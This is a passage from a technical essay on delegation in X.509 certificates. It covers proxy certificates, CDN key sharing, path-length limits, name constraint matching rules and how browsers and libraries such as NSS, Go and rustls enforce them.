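X.509 itself later gained a second depth limit, for people who are not CAs. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, Welch and colleagues, 2004), usually cited as RFC 3820, defined it for computing grids, which pool machines belonging to many organisations. In its example, an engineer named Steve wants a file transfer service to move large files between his company's machines while his laptop is offline. The storage machines don't recognise the transfer service, so it needs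 proof that it is acting for Steve. Steve's key is on a smartcard that he would rather not leave with anyone, and as an ordinary user he can't sign certificates for others.

A proxy certificate is an exception that lets Steve delegate. The transfer service generates its own key pair and sends a request to Steve's laptop, which signs a certificate for the new key. Neither private key is shared, which avoids the key lending that worried the SPKI group. The certificate must not have the CA flag on, and the only certificates its key can sign are further proxy certificates. Its subject name is the issuer's name with one component added, which ties it visibly to Steve.

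Each proxy certificate has an optional depth field, pCPathLenConstraint, which gives the maximum number of proxies that may follow. Zero means none, and leaving the field out means no limit. The verifier applies the limit with a counter much like the one for CAs. This counter needs no exemption for self-issued certificates, because every proxy's name is longer than its issuer's.

Tuecke and colleagues meant the number to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen proxy. A service that starts computing jobs may refuse a request unless the requester can delegate a proxy to it. An attacker who steals a proxy that has reached its depth limit can't delegate, and so can't start more jobs through such a service. A legitimate job that turns out to need another level of delegation fails for the same reason.

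They also valued being able to delegate onward without planning. Under the main alternative they considered, Steve would have had to know every service and machine in advance and sign a separate certificate for each. With proxies, the transfer service can bring in a storage machine that Steve has never heard of. This is the SPKI group's point about unpredictable depth, and it may be why the field is optional.

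Besides limiting depth, Steve can write a policy into the proxy that lets the transfer service read only certain files and write only certain others, and he can make the proxy expire within hours. A proxy further down the chain inherits only the rights that every policy above it allows. Someone who breaks into the transfer service could then replace the files it may write with bogus ones, but could not read or change files the policy doesn't cover. These limits restrict what a thief can do with the stolen key itself, which a depth limit does not.

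### Website owners who lend their keys

The web has been a large, unplanned test of the argument for no control. An ordinary website certificate does not let its owner delegate, but many owners need to because they hire content delivery networks (CDNs), companies that keep copies of a site on servers around the world. Each of those servers must prove to a visitor's browser that it is the site.

Many owners responded by handing over their keys. *Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem*, by Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues, examined scans of the whole internet from October 2013 to March 2015. It found that over 76% of organisations shared at least one private key with a hosting provider, and that a break-in at the most popular provider could have exposed the keys of 60% of the thousand top-ranked domains. The paper defines sharing broadly, counting any key in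 use at an internet address that belongs to another organisation, so the figures include keys on rented servers as well as keys that owners deliberately uploaded. Even so, the 76% figure is hard to reconcile with the SPKI group's assumption that people value their keys too much to lend them.

Chuat and colleagues describe Keyless SSL, a product of the CDN company Cloudflare, in which the site owner keeps the key on its own server. The CDN's machines contact that server whenever a new connection needs an operation with the key.

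Chuat and colleagues proposed adapting proxy certificates so that site owners could delegate openly. A verifier would split the chain at the website's ordinary certificate and check everything down to that point under the normal rules. It would then run the same algorithm again on the proxies below, with the website's certificate as the trust anchor, ignoring the CA flag. Each proxy could cover the same names as the certificate above it or fewer. If *P*ᵢ is the set of names still allowed after proxy *i*, *C*ᵢ the set its name constraints permit and *S*ᵢ the names listed in the proxy itself, then

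*P*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ ∩ *S*ᵢ

and *P*₀ is the set of names in the website's own certificate. A CDN with a proxy for www.example.com could sign another for www.example.com, but not one for admin.example.com.

RFC 3820 added a new depth field, but this design reuses the existing path-length field and restarts the count at the website's certificate. A CA's limit on its intermediates therefore has no effect on how far a site owner may delegate. The ordinary validation algorithm doesn't count the last certificate in a chain, so a CDN whose proxy has a limit of zero could still sign one more working proxy, which RFC 3820 would forbid. The damage would be small, since the extra proxy could cover only names the CDN already had. Chuat and colleagues similarly argue that, under this design as a whole, an owner who issues proxies badly can harm only that owner's domain.

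*Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS* (Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the simpler scheme that the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised instead. The CA marks the website's certificate to permit delegation. The owner can then sign small credentials, each little more than a key and an expiry time, which by default is at most seven days away. The holder of a credential cannot create another, so the flag allows exactly one level of delegation. Barnes and colleagues preferred this scheme to proxy certificates mainly because it requires no changes to the code that checks certificate chains, and because X.509's many fields could interact in ways a site owner didn't intend. Given the record of that code, this is a good reason, but it has little to do with how many levels of delegation there should be.

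### Karp's argument against blocking delegation

Alan Karp, who has worked on delegation for decades, thinks the SPKI group should have left the flag out. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a 2026 article for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, he argues that anyone who limits delegation presumes to know how the other party runs its business. A maximum depth of three might suit every partner today but fail when one of them adds a security check that needs a fourth level.

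In Karp's best example, you have permission to query and update a database, but you have reached the maximum delegation depth. You want to run a query with a program you only half trust. It would be safer to give the program a credential that only allows queries, but that would take one more level of delegation. You may be tempted to give it your own credential instead, which would also let it update the database in your name. A limit meant for safety would then have led you to give the program more power than it would otherwise have had.

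The obvious fix, exempting delegations to one's own programs, is unreliable because a verifier can't determine from keys and signatures whose program holds a key. X.509's exemption for self-issued certificates has the same weakness.

Credential sharing also makes it harder to tell who did what. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report v0.1 Editor's Draft* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, edited by Karp) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. After a true delegation, the delegator can revoke the new holder's access separately and see what that holder did. Neither is possible when two parties use one credential. This mainly hurts the person who shared the credential. In the scheme the report describes, Alice delegates to Bob and holds him responsible for whatever happens afterwards, and Bob does the same with his own delegates. If Bob shares his key, Alice still knows to blame him,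 but he can no longer tell which of his delegates misbehaved.

Karp would replace the ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate" or "Only delegate according to this policy". Most people would comply unless the request stopped them doing their jobs. Those who didn't comply could give a reason, and the log of exceptions would show where the policy needed changing.

*Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026) compared systems that might carry permissions for AI agents and found that every one either enforces a rule or rejects it, so none can express such a request. The draft lists this as a gap. It also deliberately leaves "do not delegate further" out of its criteria, on the grounds that a ban only pushes delegation out of view. Karp contributed to the draft, so this isn't independent support.

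### When a hard stop works

A request is no use against a thief or a dishonest holder. Karp (2025) partly conceded this in a mailing-list exchange, writing that anyone who wants to enforce a policy will "have to mediate delegations in some way", though credential sharing would remain a problem.

That problem is more serious when the workarounds are easy. If a key is locked in hardware that won't release it, the holder can lend it only by lending the hardware. Ellison and colleagues acknowledged this but added that the holder could still sign on request for somebody else, although a device with no network connection would make that awkward. Tuecke and colleagues similarly warned, in a different setting, that an intruder can't steal the keys in a hardware module but can use them for as long as the break-in lasts. A hard stop is therefore strongest when the key is both in hardware and offline.

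Most keys are not so well protected. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, a 2026 conference talk, reported on 945,560 leaked private keys and matched 42,690 of them to website and other certificates. These keys were not shared deliberately, but software that publishes a key by accident could certainly have been used to share it deliberately.

Proxying has drawbacks too, since the holder must stay online, handle every request and accept the delay. When Karp mentioned it as a substitute for delegation in an earlier discussion of digital credentials, Sporny (2021) replied that it was "not very viable". That supports Karp's view that people need real delegation, but it also weakens the claim that a ban is pointless, because a ban that forces people into a slow and laborious workaround will deter many of them.

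In the Commerce Department's case, the flag still works even if a manufacturer cheats. A manufacturer could sign an export declaration for another company's software, but the signature would be the manufacturer's own, and the department would have a contract with that manufacturer. The flag guarantees that the department chose the signer, whoever asked for the signature.

### Which objections apply to public CAs

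Public CAs are more like the Commerce Department than Karp's database user, because their whole business is signing on request. If another organisation wants certificates, the parent would much rather have the approved CA check and sign each request than let that organisation become a CA too. The proxy service defeats the purpose of a limit in other systems, but for public CAs it is close to what the limit is meant to achieve. It does harm only if the CA signs without checking.

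A CA can still lend its key, and a path-length limit can't detect this. But a CA that does so risks its entire business, far more than the one site a website owner risks by giving a key to a CDN. Cangialosi and colleagues measured widespread sharing of website keys, which path-length limits don't govern.

Width also matters less, because CAs appoint few other CAs. In the same scans, Cangialosi and colleagues counted 1,946 valid intermediate certificates and 5,067,476 valid leaf certificates, or roughly one intermediate for every 2,600 leaves. People can review a list that short one entry at a time, though they sometimes miss things, as TURKTRUST's auditors did.

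TURKTRUST's accident is also the best argument for a hard limit on onward delegation. Karp assumes the holder knows about the limit and has a reason to evade it. TURKTRUST's two customers were only supposed to get ordinary certificates, so they would have had no such reason.

How hard it is to predict depth depends on a CA's position in the chain. If an intermediate will sign only leaf certificates, its parent knows from the start that a path length of zero is enough. Higher up, the SPKI group's objection holds, as the extra level in Let's Encrypt's new chains shows.

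Karp's point about careful narrowing applies fully to public CAs. Suppose a company wants to issue its own certificates, and an intermediate with a path-length limit of zero is willing to appoint it as a CA for the company's domain only. Verifiers would reject every certificate the company signed, just as they would if its authority were unlimited, because the limit applies however narrow the new CA's authority is. The intermediate would have to ask its parent to appoint the company or keep signing the company's certificates itself.

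## How name constraints define and narrow a CA's scope

A parent that wants to confine another CA to one company's domain puts a name constraints extension in that CA's certificate. RFC 5280 gives the extension two lists of subtrees, and each subtree has three fields:

| Part | Field | Contents | Optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | permittedSubtrees | one or more subtrees that later certificates may use | yes |
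| Extension | excludedSubtrees | one or more subtrees that they may not use | yes |
| Each subtree | base | a name, such as example.com | no |
| Each subtree | minimum | a number of levels below the base | yes, zero by default |
| Each subtree | maximum | a number of levels below the base | yes |

A CA that uses name constraints must include a list of permitted subtrees, a list of excluded subtrees, or both. A subtree is part of a name space, such as the domain example.com and everything beneath it. A name that matches both lists is excluded. The lists restrict names in certificates further down the chain, not in the certificate that contains them.

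In the full X.509 standard, the minimum and maximum fields can start a subtree some levels below its base or end it at a certain depth. Cooper and colleagues removed both options by requiring a minimum of zero and no maximum. Some of their matching rules restore part of this flexibility with a leading period, which has caused a lot of confusion.

### How each type of name matches

The base of a subtree can be any type of name that a SAN can hold, and each type has its own matching rule.

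**DNS names.** A DNS name matches a constraint if you can build it by adding zero or more labels (the parts between the dots) to the left of the constraint. The constraint example.com therefore covers example.com, www.example.com and everything deeper, but not badexample.com, because "bad" is not a separate label. This question came up in 2020 on the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates. In the thread *Question on BR 3.2.2.6*, one participant feared that a constraint of gov.XX might allow www.nogov.XX, and another replied that the label rule prevents this.

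**URIs.** A URI is a web address or similar identifier, and the constraint applies only to its host name. A constraint without a leading period covers exactly one host, so example.com covers only that host, whereas the same text in a DNS constraint covers the whole domain. With a leading period, .example.com covers www.example.com and my.host.example.com but not example.com, so a parent CA needs both entries to allow every URI in the domain. A verifier applying a URI constraint must reject a certificate containing a URI that has no host name or has an IP address in its place, because there is no host name to compare with the constraint.

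Email address constraints follow the same pattern as URI constraints. The constraint example.com covers ann@example.com but not ann@mail.example.com, while .example.com covers only the second address. RFC 5280 also allowed a constraint to specify a single mailbox, but a later amendment removed that option.

An IP address constraint is an address followed by a mask of the same length, which marks the bits that must match. The range 192.0.2.0/24, for example, becomes the eight bytes C0 00 02 00 FF FF FF 00. IPv6 addresses are four times as long, so an IPv6 constraint takes 32 bytes.

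**Distinguished names.** A distinguished name matches if it begins with the attributes in the constraint, in the same order. A parent can use this rule to recreate PEM's name subordination for a single CA by permitting only names that begin with that CA's own. The verifier applies the constraint to the subject field and to any distinguished names in the SAN. Cooper and colleagues tell CAs to write the constraint in the same text encoding as the names it governs, because some programs can't match the same words in two different encodings.

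| Type | Constraint | Covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS name | example.com | example.com, www.example.com | badexample.com |
| URI (host part) | example.com | example.com | www.example.com |
| URI (host part) | .example.com | www.example.com | example.com |
| Email address | example.com | ann@example.com | ann@mail.example.com |
| Email address | .example.com | ann@mail.example.com | ann@example.com |
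| IP address | 192.0.2.0/24 | 192.0.2.7 | 192.0.3.7 |
| Distinguished name | US, Example Inc | US, Example Inc, Sales | US, Other Inc |

### Updating the lists down the chain

The verifier keeps a permitted set and an excluded set for each type of name. Normally it starts with every name permitted and none excluded. At each certificate it does the following:

1. It checks the certificate's own names. Every name in the subject field and the SAN must be inside the permitted set for its type and outside the excluded set.
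2. If another certificate follows, it updates the sets. The new permitted set is the intersection of the old one and the certificate's permitted list, so it keeps only names that are in both. The new excluded set is the union of the old one and the certificate's excluded list, so it keeps names that are in either.

If a certificate's permitted list has no entry of a given type, the permitted set for that type stays as it was.

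For one type of name, let *P*ᵢ and *E*ᵢ be the permitted and excluded sets after certificate *i*, and let *p*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ be the names that certificate *i* itself permits and excludes. If the certificate permits nothing of this type, treat *p*ᵢ as the set of all names. Then

*P*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *p*ᵢ

*E*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ₋₁ ∪ *e*ᵢ

and the names that the next certificate may use are those in *P*ᵢ but not in *E*ᵢ.

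Path validation intersects the permitted sets and takes the union of the excluded sets, so the permitted set can never grow and the excluded set can never shrink. Each CA's scope is therefore the same as its parent's or narrower. The path-length counter limits authority in the same way, by always keeping the smaller number.

Intersections are easy to compute for domain names because the names form a tree, so two DNS subtrees either nest or don't overlap. If they nest, their intersection is the smaller subtree, so intersecting example.com with mail.example.com leaves only mail.example.com. Subtrees that don't overlap, such as example.com and example.net, have an empty intersection. Once a permitted set is empty, no later certificate can add names to it, and the verifier will reject any name of that type.

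A program can check a name without computing these sets. The certificate library of the Go programming language (Go, 2025) tests each name against every CA's lists separately. The name must match every permitted list that has entries of its type, and it must not match any excluded list. This gives the same answer because a name is in an intersection exactly when it is in every set.

### A worked chain

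Suppose a trust anchor signs a certificate for A, A signs one for B, and B signs leaf certificates. A's certificate permits the DNS subtree example.com. B's certificate permits eng.example.com and test.com, and excludes secret.eng.example.com.

| After processing | Permitted DNS names | Excluded DNS names | Permitted IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor | all | none | all |
| A | example.com | none | all |
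| B | eng.example.com | secret.eng.example.com | all |

In the last row, eng.example.com survives because it lies inside example.com. The other name that B's certificate permits, test.com, has no overlap with example.com, so it drops out. The verifier then judges four leaf certificates:

| Name in the leaf | Inside the permitted set? | Inside the excluded set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| www.eng.example.com | yes | no | accepted |
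| test.com | no | no | rejected |
| secret.eng.example.com | yes | yes | rejected |
| 10.1.1.1 | yes, all addresses are | no | accepted |

The entry for test.com in B's certificate has no effect, but it isn't an error, and B can still issue for eng.example.com. The test file that Go (2017) uses for its library includes an intermediate that lists a name its root never granted. Validation passes if the leaf doesn't use that name and fails if it does.

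Every name in a leaf certificate must satisfy the name constraints. If B put www.eng.example.com and test.com in one certificate, the verifier would reject the whole certificate, even for a visitor to www.eng.example.com.

Excluding secret.eng.example.com is easier than permitting every other host under eng.example.com individually, which would require a separate entry for each host and a new certificate for B each time someone added one.

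### Types of name that no constraint mentions

The last leaf in the table is for an IP address, a type of name that neither A's nor B's certificate mentions. A permitted list rules out every other name of the same type but has no effect on names of other types. A and B can therefore both issue certificates for any IP address, even though A's certificate permits only one domain.

This is the main gap in the standard. An attacker who held B's key could impersonate any of the office routers, internal servers and public services that answer at numeric addresses. A certificate for a numeric address is still less dangerous than one for a bank's domain, because most people reach websites by name.

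The obvious repair would be a permitted list with no IP addresses in it, but the format has no way to express that. A list with no entries for a type leaves the type unrestricted, and any entry permits at least something. The parent has to exclude all addresses instead:

```
A's certificate, repaired
  permitted:  DNS name    example.com
  excluded:   IP address  0.0.0.0/0    (8 zero bytes)
              IP address  ::/0         (32 zero bytes)
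```

A mask of zeros requires no bits to match, so each range covers every address in its IP version. Both entries are necessary because neither range covers the other version. With this certificate for A, the leaf for 10.1.1.1 fails. B can't reverse the exclusion, because exclusions are combined by union and B can only add to them. The industry's rules for constrained intermediates, in a section titled *Technically Constrained TLS Subordinate CA Name Constraints*, require the 32 zero bytes whenever the permitted list has no IPv6 range.

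That requirement applies even if the permitted list has an IPv4 range, though it may then be redundant. The standard treats IPv4 and IPv6 addresses as a single type, so permitting some IPv4 addresses should already rule out all IPv6 ones. Go's tests confirm that its library works this way. Excluding the IPv6 range explicitly adds 32 bytes and protects users of any program that treats the two as separate types.

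Restricting DNS names and IP addresses is enough for websites, because browsers compare a site's address only with these types. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* also forbid every other type in a website certificate's SAN, although someone who stole a CA's key would ignore that rule. But if a mail program trusts the same anchor for email, A could certify anyone's email address. The parent can prevent this by listing the company's mail domain as permitted, which rules out all other email addresses.

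RFC 5280 provides no way to constrain some types of name, and leaves that to other documents. One is otherName, a catch-all SAN type for names that the standard's designers didn't anticipate, such as the account names of Kerberos, a network login system. Under Go's tests, a leaf with an unknown type of name must pass even when the root permits only foo.com. This is harmless if nothing reads the name, but a company that used such names for logins would get no protection from its DNS constraints.

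Forbidding unmentioned name types by default would also have caused problems. Nearly every certificate has a distinguished name in its subject field, so a parent that permitted only example.com would have accidentally blocked those certificates, and every constraint would have had to mention distinguished names as well. New types of name would have failed under every existing constrained CA. The open default avoids these problems but makes a short constraint look stricter than it is, so it was probably the wrong choice for an extension whose whole purpose is to limit authority.

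### Wildcards and host names in the wrong field

RFC 5280 leaves the meaning of wildcard names such as \*.google.com to applications, so it also doesn't specify how they interact with name constraints.

In the worked chain, suppose B signs a certificate for \*.eng.example.com. If a browser treats the asterisk as an ordinary label, the name is within the permitted eng.example.com subtree and outside the excluded secret.eng.example.com subtree. A browser that checked nothing more would accept the certificate for secret.eng.example.com, the one host that B's constraints were meant to protect. Go's library would reject the certificate because it also checks whether a wildcard could match an excluded name, which the standard doesn't require.

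Common names cause a similar problem, because DNS constraints apply only to DNS names in the SAN. The rules for secure websites once required browsers to take the host name from the common name when a certificate had no SAN, so a constrained CA could avoid its constraints by omitting the SAN. Florian Weimer reported this in August 2013 to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the official list of reported errors in internet standards. He argued that DNS constraints therefore did not technically constrain the CA for websites, and proposed that any program taking DNS names from the subject field should apply the constraints to them, as Mozilla's code already did.

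The area director, Sean Turner, rejected the report two days later, calling it a significant technical change that did not reflect what the working group had intended. He may have been right on procedure, since errata are for fixing mistakes in a text, not for changing what its writers decided. But Weimer was asking for host names to be treated the way RFC 5280 already treats email addresses. Some old certificates hold an email address in the subject field, and the verifier must apply email constraints to that address if the certificate has no SAN.

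### Exempt certificates and optional support

Self-issued certificates in the middle of a chain are exempt from name checks, just as they are from the path-length count. Suppose a CA, Example Trust, may issue only for distinguished names that begin with "US, Customer Inc". When it changes keys, it signs a certificate for its new key under its own name, and that name is outside the permitted set. Without the exemption, verifiers would reject every chain through the new key.

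The exemption for self-issued certificates does less harm to name constraints than to path-length limits, where it lets a CA clone itself under the same name. The verifier skips only the self-issued certificate's own names and applies the permitted and excluded sets unchanged through to the leaf, so a clone of Example Trust can issue only for Customer Inc. The verifier does check a self-issued certificate's names when that certificate is the last in the chain, the only position where anybody relies on them.

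RFC 5280 requires verifiers to support only one type of name constraint, the type that applies to distinguished names. It recommends support for constraints on DNS names, IP addresses, email addresses and URIs. Browsers identify a site by its host name, so the required type matters least to them.

Missing support for name constraints is less dangerous because CAs must mark the extension critical. A verifier that can't process a critical constraint on DNS names must reject any later certificate in the chain that contains a DNS name, so missing support should make connections fail rather than allow forged ones. But Cooper and colleagues advise verifiers against checking whether certificates follow the rules written for CAs, so if a CA wrongly marks the extension non-critical, a verifier that doesn't support it can ignore the limit.

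### The leading period in DNS constraints

RFC 5280 gives leading periods a meaning for URIs and email addresses but doesn't mention them for DNS names. People write them in DNS constraints anyway. In the CA/Browser Forum thread, one participant pointed out that DNS constraints have no leading period, and another replied with examples from Amazon's documentation that had one. A developer on Go's issue tracker noticed the same mismatch between the standard and published examples.

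On February 27, 2020, the date of that exchange on the mailing list, Ryan Sleevi reported the ambiguity to the RFC Editor. Sleevi described three ways to read a DNS constraint of .example.com:

- It is a mistake, because a DNS name in a certificate can't begin with a period.
- It has the URI meaning, covering www.example.com but not example.com.
- The period has no effect, and the constraint covers both.

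Sleevi wrote that software seemed to have settled on ignoring the leading period. Go's code cites Sleevi's report but follows the URI meaning, which a comment in the code describes as widely supported. These two accounts of common practice conflict. If a CA's certificate permits only .example.com, a leaf certificate for example.com will pass in a program that ignores the period and fail in Go. The bug report *JDK 8311546* records a problem with the leading period in Java as well.

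Which meaning is safer depends on the list. The URI meaning is stricter in a permitted list, because it leaves out example.com, while ignoring the period is stricter in an excluded list. If a parent excluded .example.com to protect a whole domain, Go's library would still accept a certificate for example.com, usually the most valuable name in the domain.

A parent can avoid the problem by leaving out the leading period, since everyone agrees on what example.com means. But then it can't permit the subdomains without the domain itself, because excluding example.com would exclude the subdomains too. Setting X.509's minimum field to one would permit only the subdomains by starting the subtree one level below its base, but RFC 5280 fixes the field at zero.

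Sleevi proposed requiring the ordinary DNS name syntax, which has no leading period. The report is marked "held for document update", so the fix won't be made until someone revises the standard.

### Names outside the English alphabet

The domain name system was built for English letters, digits and hyphens, so software converts other characters into an encoded form. The label 大学 ("university") becomes xn--pss25c. DNS names in certificates and constraints always use the encoded form, and the verifier compares them one label at a time, ignoring case.

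Email addresses were harder because the part before the @ can also contain non-ASCII characters, which the existing email name type couldn't hold. *Internationalized Email Addresses in X.509 Certificates* (RFC 8398; Melnikov and Chuang, 2018) added a new name type for these addresses.

A new name type raises the problem of unmentioned types again. Many CAs already had certificates confining them to email addresses at one company, but those constraints didn't mention the new type because it didn't exist when the parent wrote them. Under the ordinary rules, such a CA could have issued a certificate for any address with a Chinese character before the @. RFC 8398 therefore extended the existing email constraints to cover the new type. This works because both types hold the same kind of address, so it wouldn't help with a type that has no older equivalent.

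A companion document, *Internationalization Updates to RFC 5280* (RFC 8399; Housley, 2018), removed constraints on single mailboxes. A constraint written in the old email type couldn't specify a mailbox like 医生@example.com, and Housley noted that nobody used single-mailbox constraints. Email constraints now apply only to the part of the address after the @.

The 2018 documents allowed the domain in a new-style address to appear in its original characters, while other names kept the encoded form. To compare the two, a verifier had to decode domain names while checking constraints. Housley (2024) reports in a revised version (RFC 9549) that this requirement led to complicated code and at least two security vulnerabilities, and cites a flaw in OpenSSL's decoder.

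RFC 9549 and its counterpart for email, RFC 9598 by Melnikov, Chuang and Bonnell, replaced the earlier pair in March and May 2024. Domain names now stay encoded everywhere in a certificate. A constraint of xn--pss25c.example.com covers both student@xn--pss25c.example.com and 医生@xn--pss25c.example.com. The verifier can check either address by removing everything through the @ and comparing the rest with the constraint as plain text.

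## How well software enforces name constraints

A name constraint protects people only if their software enforces it. In 2010, Mozilla's developers knew of no browser besides their own that tried to enforce name constraints. The major browsers and libraries now do, but in 2026 researchers were still finding certificates that software accepted even though they violated a constraint.

### Mozilla's half-finished check

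Firefox handles certificates with the NSS library, which has supported name constraints since version 3.9. In 2007 the developer nelson reported in *dNSName constraints should constrain cert Common Names in EE certs when verifying* that when a certificate had no SAN, NSS took the host name from the common name but never checked it against the constraints.

According to nelson, Mozilla would have admitted certain roots to its list of trusted roots if constraints had worked on every DNS name in a website certificate. The hole still took about three years to close. In 2008 nelson posted a patch for people to try, "to see how badly it breaks the Internet", and expected little damage, knowing of no CA with a constraint on its DNS names.

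A contributor named Matt pointed out in 2010 that partial support was worse than none. A library that doesn't recognise a critical constraint safely rejects the chain. NSS recognised the extension but accepted the chain without detecting the forged name. A repair would not help anyone still running an old version, so Matt suggested two ways to stop old versions from trusting constrained CAs. CAs could put them all under a new root that only repaired software trusted, or a standards body could define another critical extension that only repaired software recognised. Nelson replied that CAs aren't liable for faulty software. Matt answered that, by that logic, the bug was a vulnerability in every current Mozilla program.

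Matt also found a gap in the next version of the patch. It checked the common name only if the certificate had no SAN at all, but the code that matched host names fell back to the common name whenever the SAN had no entry of the right type. If a certificate's SAN held only an email address, its common name would have been used to match host names without being checked. Nelson agreed that the two pieces of code had to use the same test, and Mozilla fixed the bug in NSS 3.12.7.

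Treating common names as host names also led software to reject certificates wrongly. *Name Constraints validation*, by ftweedal, describes a client program's certificate with the common name "IPA RA" and no SAN, issued by a CA limited to names under ipa.local. "IPA RA" can't be a DNS name because it contains a space, but NSS treated it as one and rejected the certificate because the name was outside the permitted subtree.

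Nelson thought the best solution was to stop reading host names from the common name, but wrote in 2010 that no browser was willing to do so yet. Firefox later phased out this fallback, and code that Mozilla reviewed for the browser ends it for certificates issued after August 23, 2016.

Firefox checked name constraints before other major browsers did, and in 2014 Liang and colleagues found that it was the only one checking them. A browser that can't apply a critical constraint should reject the chain, so this finding doesn't prove that the other browsers accepted forged certificates. Chuat and colleagues still cited it as current in 2019, but it was probably out of date by then, because tests Netflix published in 2017 had shown several programs checking constraints, though often badly.

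### Netflix's tests

Netflix built the BetterTLS test suite, released on April 10, 2017, to find out whether name constraints would prevent abuse of an internal CA. Employees have to install such a CA in their browsers to reach internal pages, and without a constraint, anyone who stole its key could impersonate an employee's bank. BetterTLS gives the example of a CA confined to internal.example.com and the address range 192.168.0.0/16.

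Each test specifies a host name or IP address for the program to reach, and a certificate with three places for a name: the common name, a DNS entry in the SAN and an IP entry in the SAN. Each place can hold a name that matches the target, a name that doesn't, or nothing. The CA above can permit or exclude DNS names or IP addresses. The suite generates every combination of these, so it is good at finding mistakes that depend on two fields at once. In a run recorded in Netflix's *BetterTLS* repository, a beta of Go 1.18 passed all 8,750 tests of name constraints.

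While building the suite, Netflix kept finding the same faults, including the common name problem from NSS. Often, a library would check the SAN against the constraints, but the program using the library would then accept a host name from the common name. Because each part could look correct by itself, Netflix recommends testing the complete program where possible.

Many programs also accepted an IP address in the common name, though the standards suggest that only host names belong there, and some of these programs didn't apply IP constraints to it. The fault still appeared in the December 2021 results, where the download tool curl 7.68.0 with OpenSSL 1.1.1f didn't enforce a certificate's IP constraints if the address was in the common name.

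Some programs also accepted a leaf certificate if just one of its names was allowed. For example, they accepted a leaf that listed both bank.com and www.example.com even though the CA's certificate excluded bank.com. RFC 5280 requires software to reject a certificate if any of its names breaks a constraint.

In the 2021 results, some programs also rejected valid certificates. Edge and OpenSSL refused some certificates with an IP address in the common name under a CA with a DNS constraint, apparently because they compared the address with that constraint, which an IP address can never satisfy. BetterTLS describes this as an acceptable precaution because it is unlikely to cause problems in practice. That seems right for websites, since the owner can move the address to the SAN.

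Suppose a CA may use only the DNS subtree localhost and addresses in 127.0.0.0/24, and it signs a leaf certificate for test.localhost and 192.168.0.1. The verifier should reject the certificate because 192.168.0.1 is outside the permitted range. But many programs check only the name they are connecting to, so a program connecting to test.localhost would accept it. Netflix records this result as a warning rather than a failure.

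The suite may also miss the case Netflix built it for. A company usually installs its internal CA as a trust anchor, and verifiers may ignore limits written in a trust anchor. In the forum discussion *Just want simple TLS for your .internal network*, 8organicbits said that BetterTLS tests constraints only on intermediates, and that Netflix had not changed the tests a year after hearing about this. If so, a program could pass all 8,750 tests and still ignore the constraint on a company's own root.

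### Go's change from one name to every name

Go's library, like some others, used to check name constraints against only the requested name. If a CA confined to example.com signed a certificate for both www.example.com and www.bank.com, a Go program connecting to www.example.com would accept it. This was harmless if the program used only the requested name, but a program that also read www.bank.com from the certificate would be relying on a name the library hadn't checked.

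In September 2017, Langley (2017) proposed checking every name in the leaf certificate in *crypto/x509*. The draft's title calls this "voice of god" style, meaning that once a certificate passes, the program can trust all of it without validating each name separately. The draft also added support for constraints on IP addresses. The final version, which Langley committed under a plainer title, added support for constraints on email addresses and URIs.

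Langley's draft was stricter than RFC 5280, which does not restrict types of name that the constraints leave out. If a CA was confined to certain DNS names, the draft also rejected any IP address, with the error "unknown or unconstrained name". It made an exception if the parent CA had excluded some IP range, because that indicated the parent had thought about IP addresses. The tests that Go adopted require the standard behaviour. The draft would have protected parent CAs that forgot about IP addresses, but it would also have rejected chains that comply with the standard and work in other software.

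Go's developers now test it against two public suites, BetterTLS and x509-limbo. They added BetterTLS in 2025, and every test passed, according to Go's *crypto/tls* commit. The security firm Trail of Bits used x509-limbo while writing a certificate checker for Python. Its engineer yossarian (2024) presented the results for that checker and others in *Implementing X.509 Path Validation for Python*, under the heading "Bugs everywhere".

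Go (2026) lists each x509-limbo test on which its library gives an unexpected answer and explains why. Several concern name constraints:

- Go doesn't support constraints on distinguished names, which is the only type that RFC 5280 requires verifiers to support.
- It rejects a critical constraint of a type it doesn't implement, even if no certificate in the chain has a name of that type. The suite's developers think such a chain should pass. Go's developers reply that the library can't process the extension and so must refuse it.
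- It accepts name constraints that a CA has not marked critical, as does every other verifier the suite's developers have tested.
- It wrongly rejects a chain that should benefit from the exemption for self-issued certificates, which the developers call a small oversight.

If a parent CA adds a distinguished name to an otherwise ordinary DNS constraint and marks the extension critical, as RFC 5280 requires, every Go program will reject the chain.

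### Support in 2026

The evidence on current browsers is thinner than the evidence on libraries. Namecoin's *Integrating Cross-Signing with Name Constraints into NSS* (2018) describes a test that placed a constraint excluding .org above the roots that Firefox trusted. Namecoin runs an alternative to the domain name system, and its developer wanted to restrict existing CAs without removing them. Every .org site in the test failed to load, including Firefox's home page, while .com sites loaded normally. For Chrome, the best recent source is a forum comment by 8organicbits, who wrote that constraints work in modern Firefox and Chrome but had not seen a sound survey of other software.

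Apple's published source code includes its own tests for name constraints, with a verification date in May 2017. One of them covers an intermediate whose constraints overlap with those above it. The 2021 results for Edge reflect how Windows behaved, because Edge then left certificate checking to the operating system. *Undocumented Windows Feature* (2021) also describes a way to make Windows apply constraints that aren't in the certificate.

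Rustls, a TLS library written in Rust, checks certificates with a companion library called rustls-webpki. In July 2023, one of the developers, cpu, added the BetterTLS tests for building chains and left those for name constraints until later (*tests*, 2023). RustSec's *Name constraints for URI names were incorrectly accepted* (2026) disclosed that rustls-webpki had been ignoring URI constraints. The library cannot check URIs, so it now rejects any chain with such a constraint.

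| Software | Name constraints | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | enforced | Namecoin's 2018 test; 8organicbits |
| Chrome | enforced | 8organicbits |
| Apple | covered by Apple's own tests | Apple's source code, test dated 2017 |
| Windows | enforced in 2021, with some valid certificates rejected | BetterTLS results for Edge |
| OpenSSL | enforced, but not considered when choosing a chain | BetterTLS results from 2021; notes in Go's tests |
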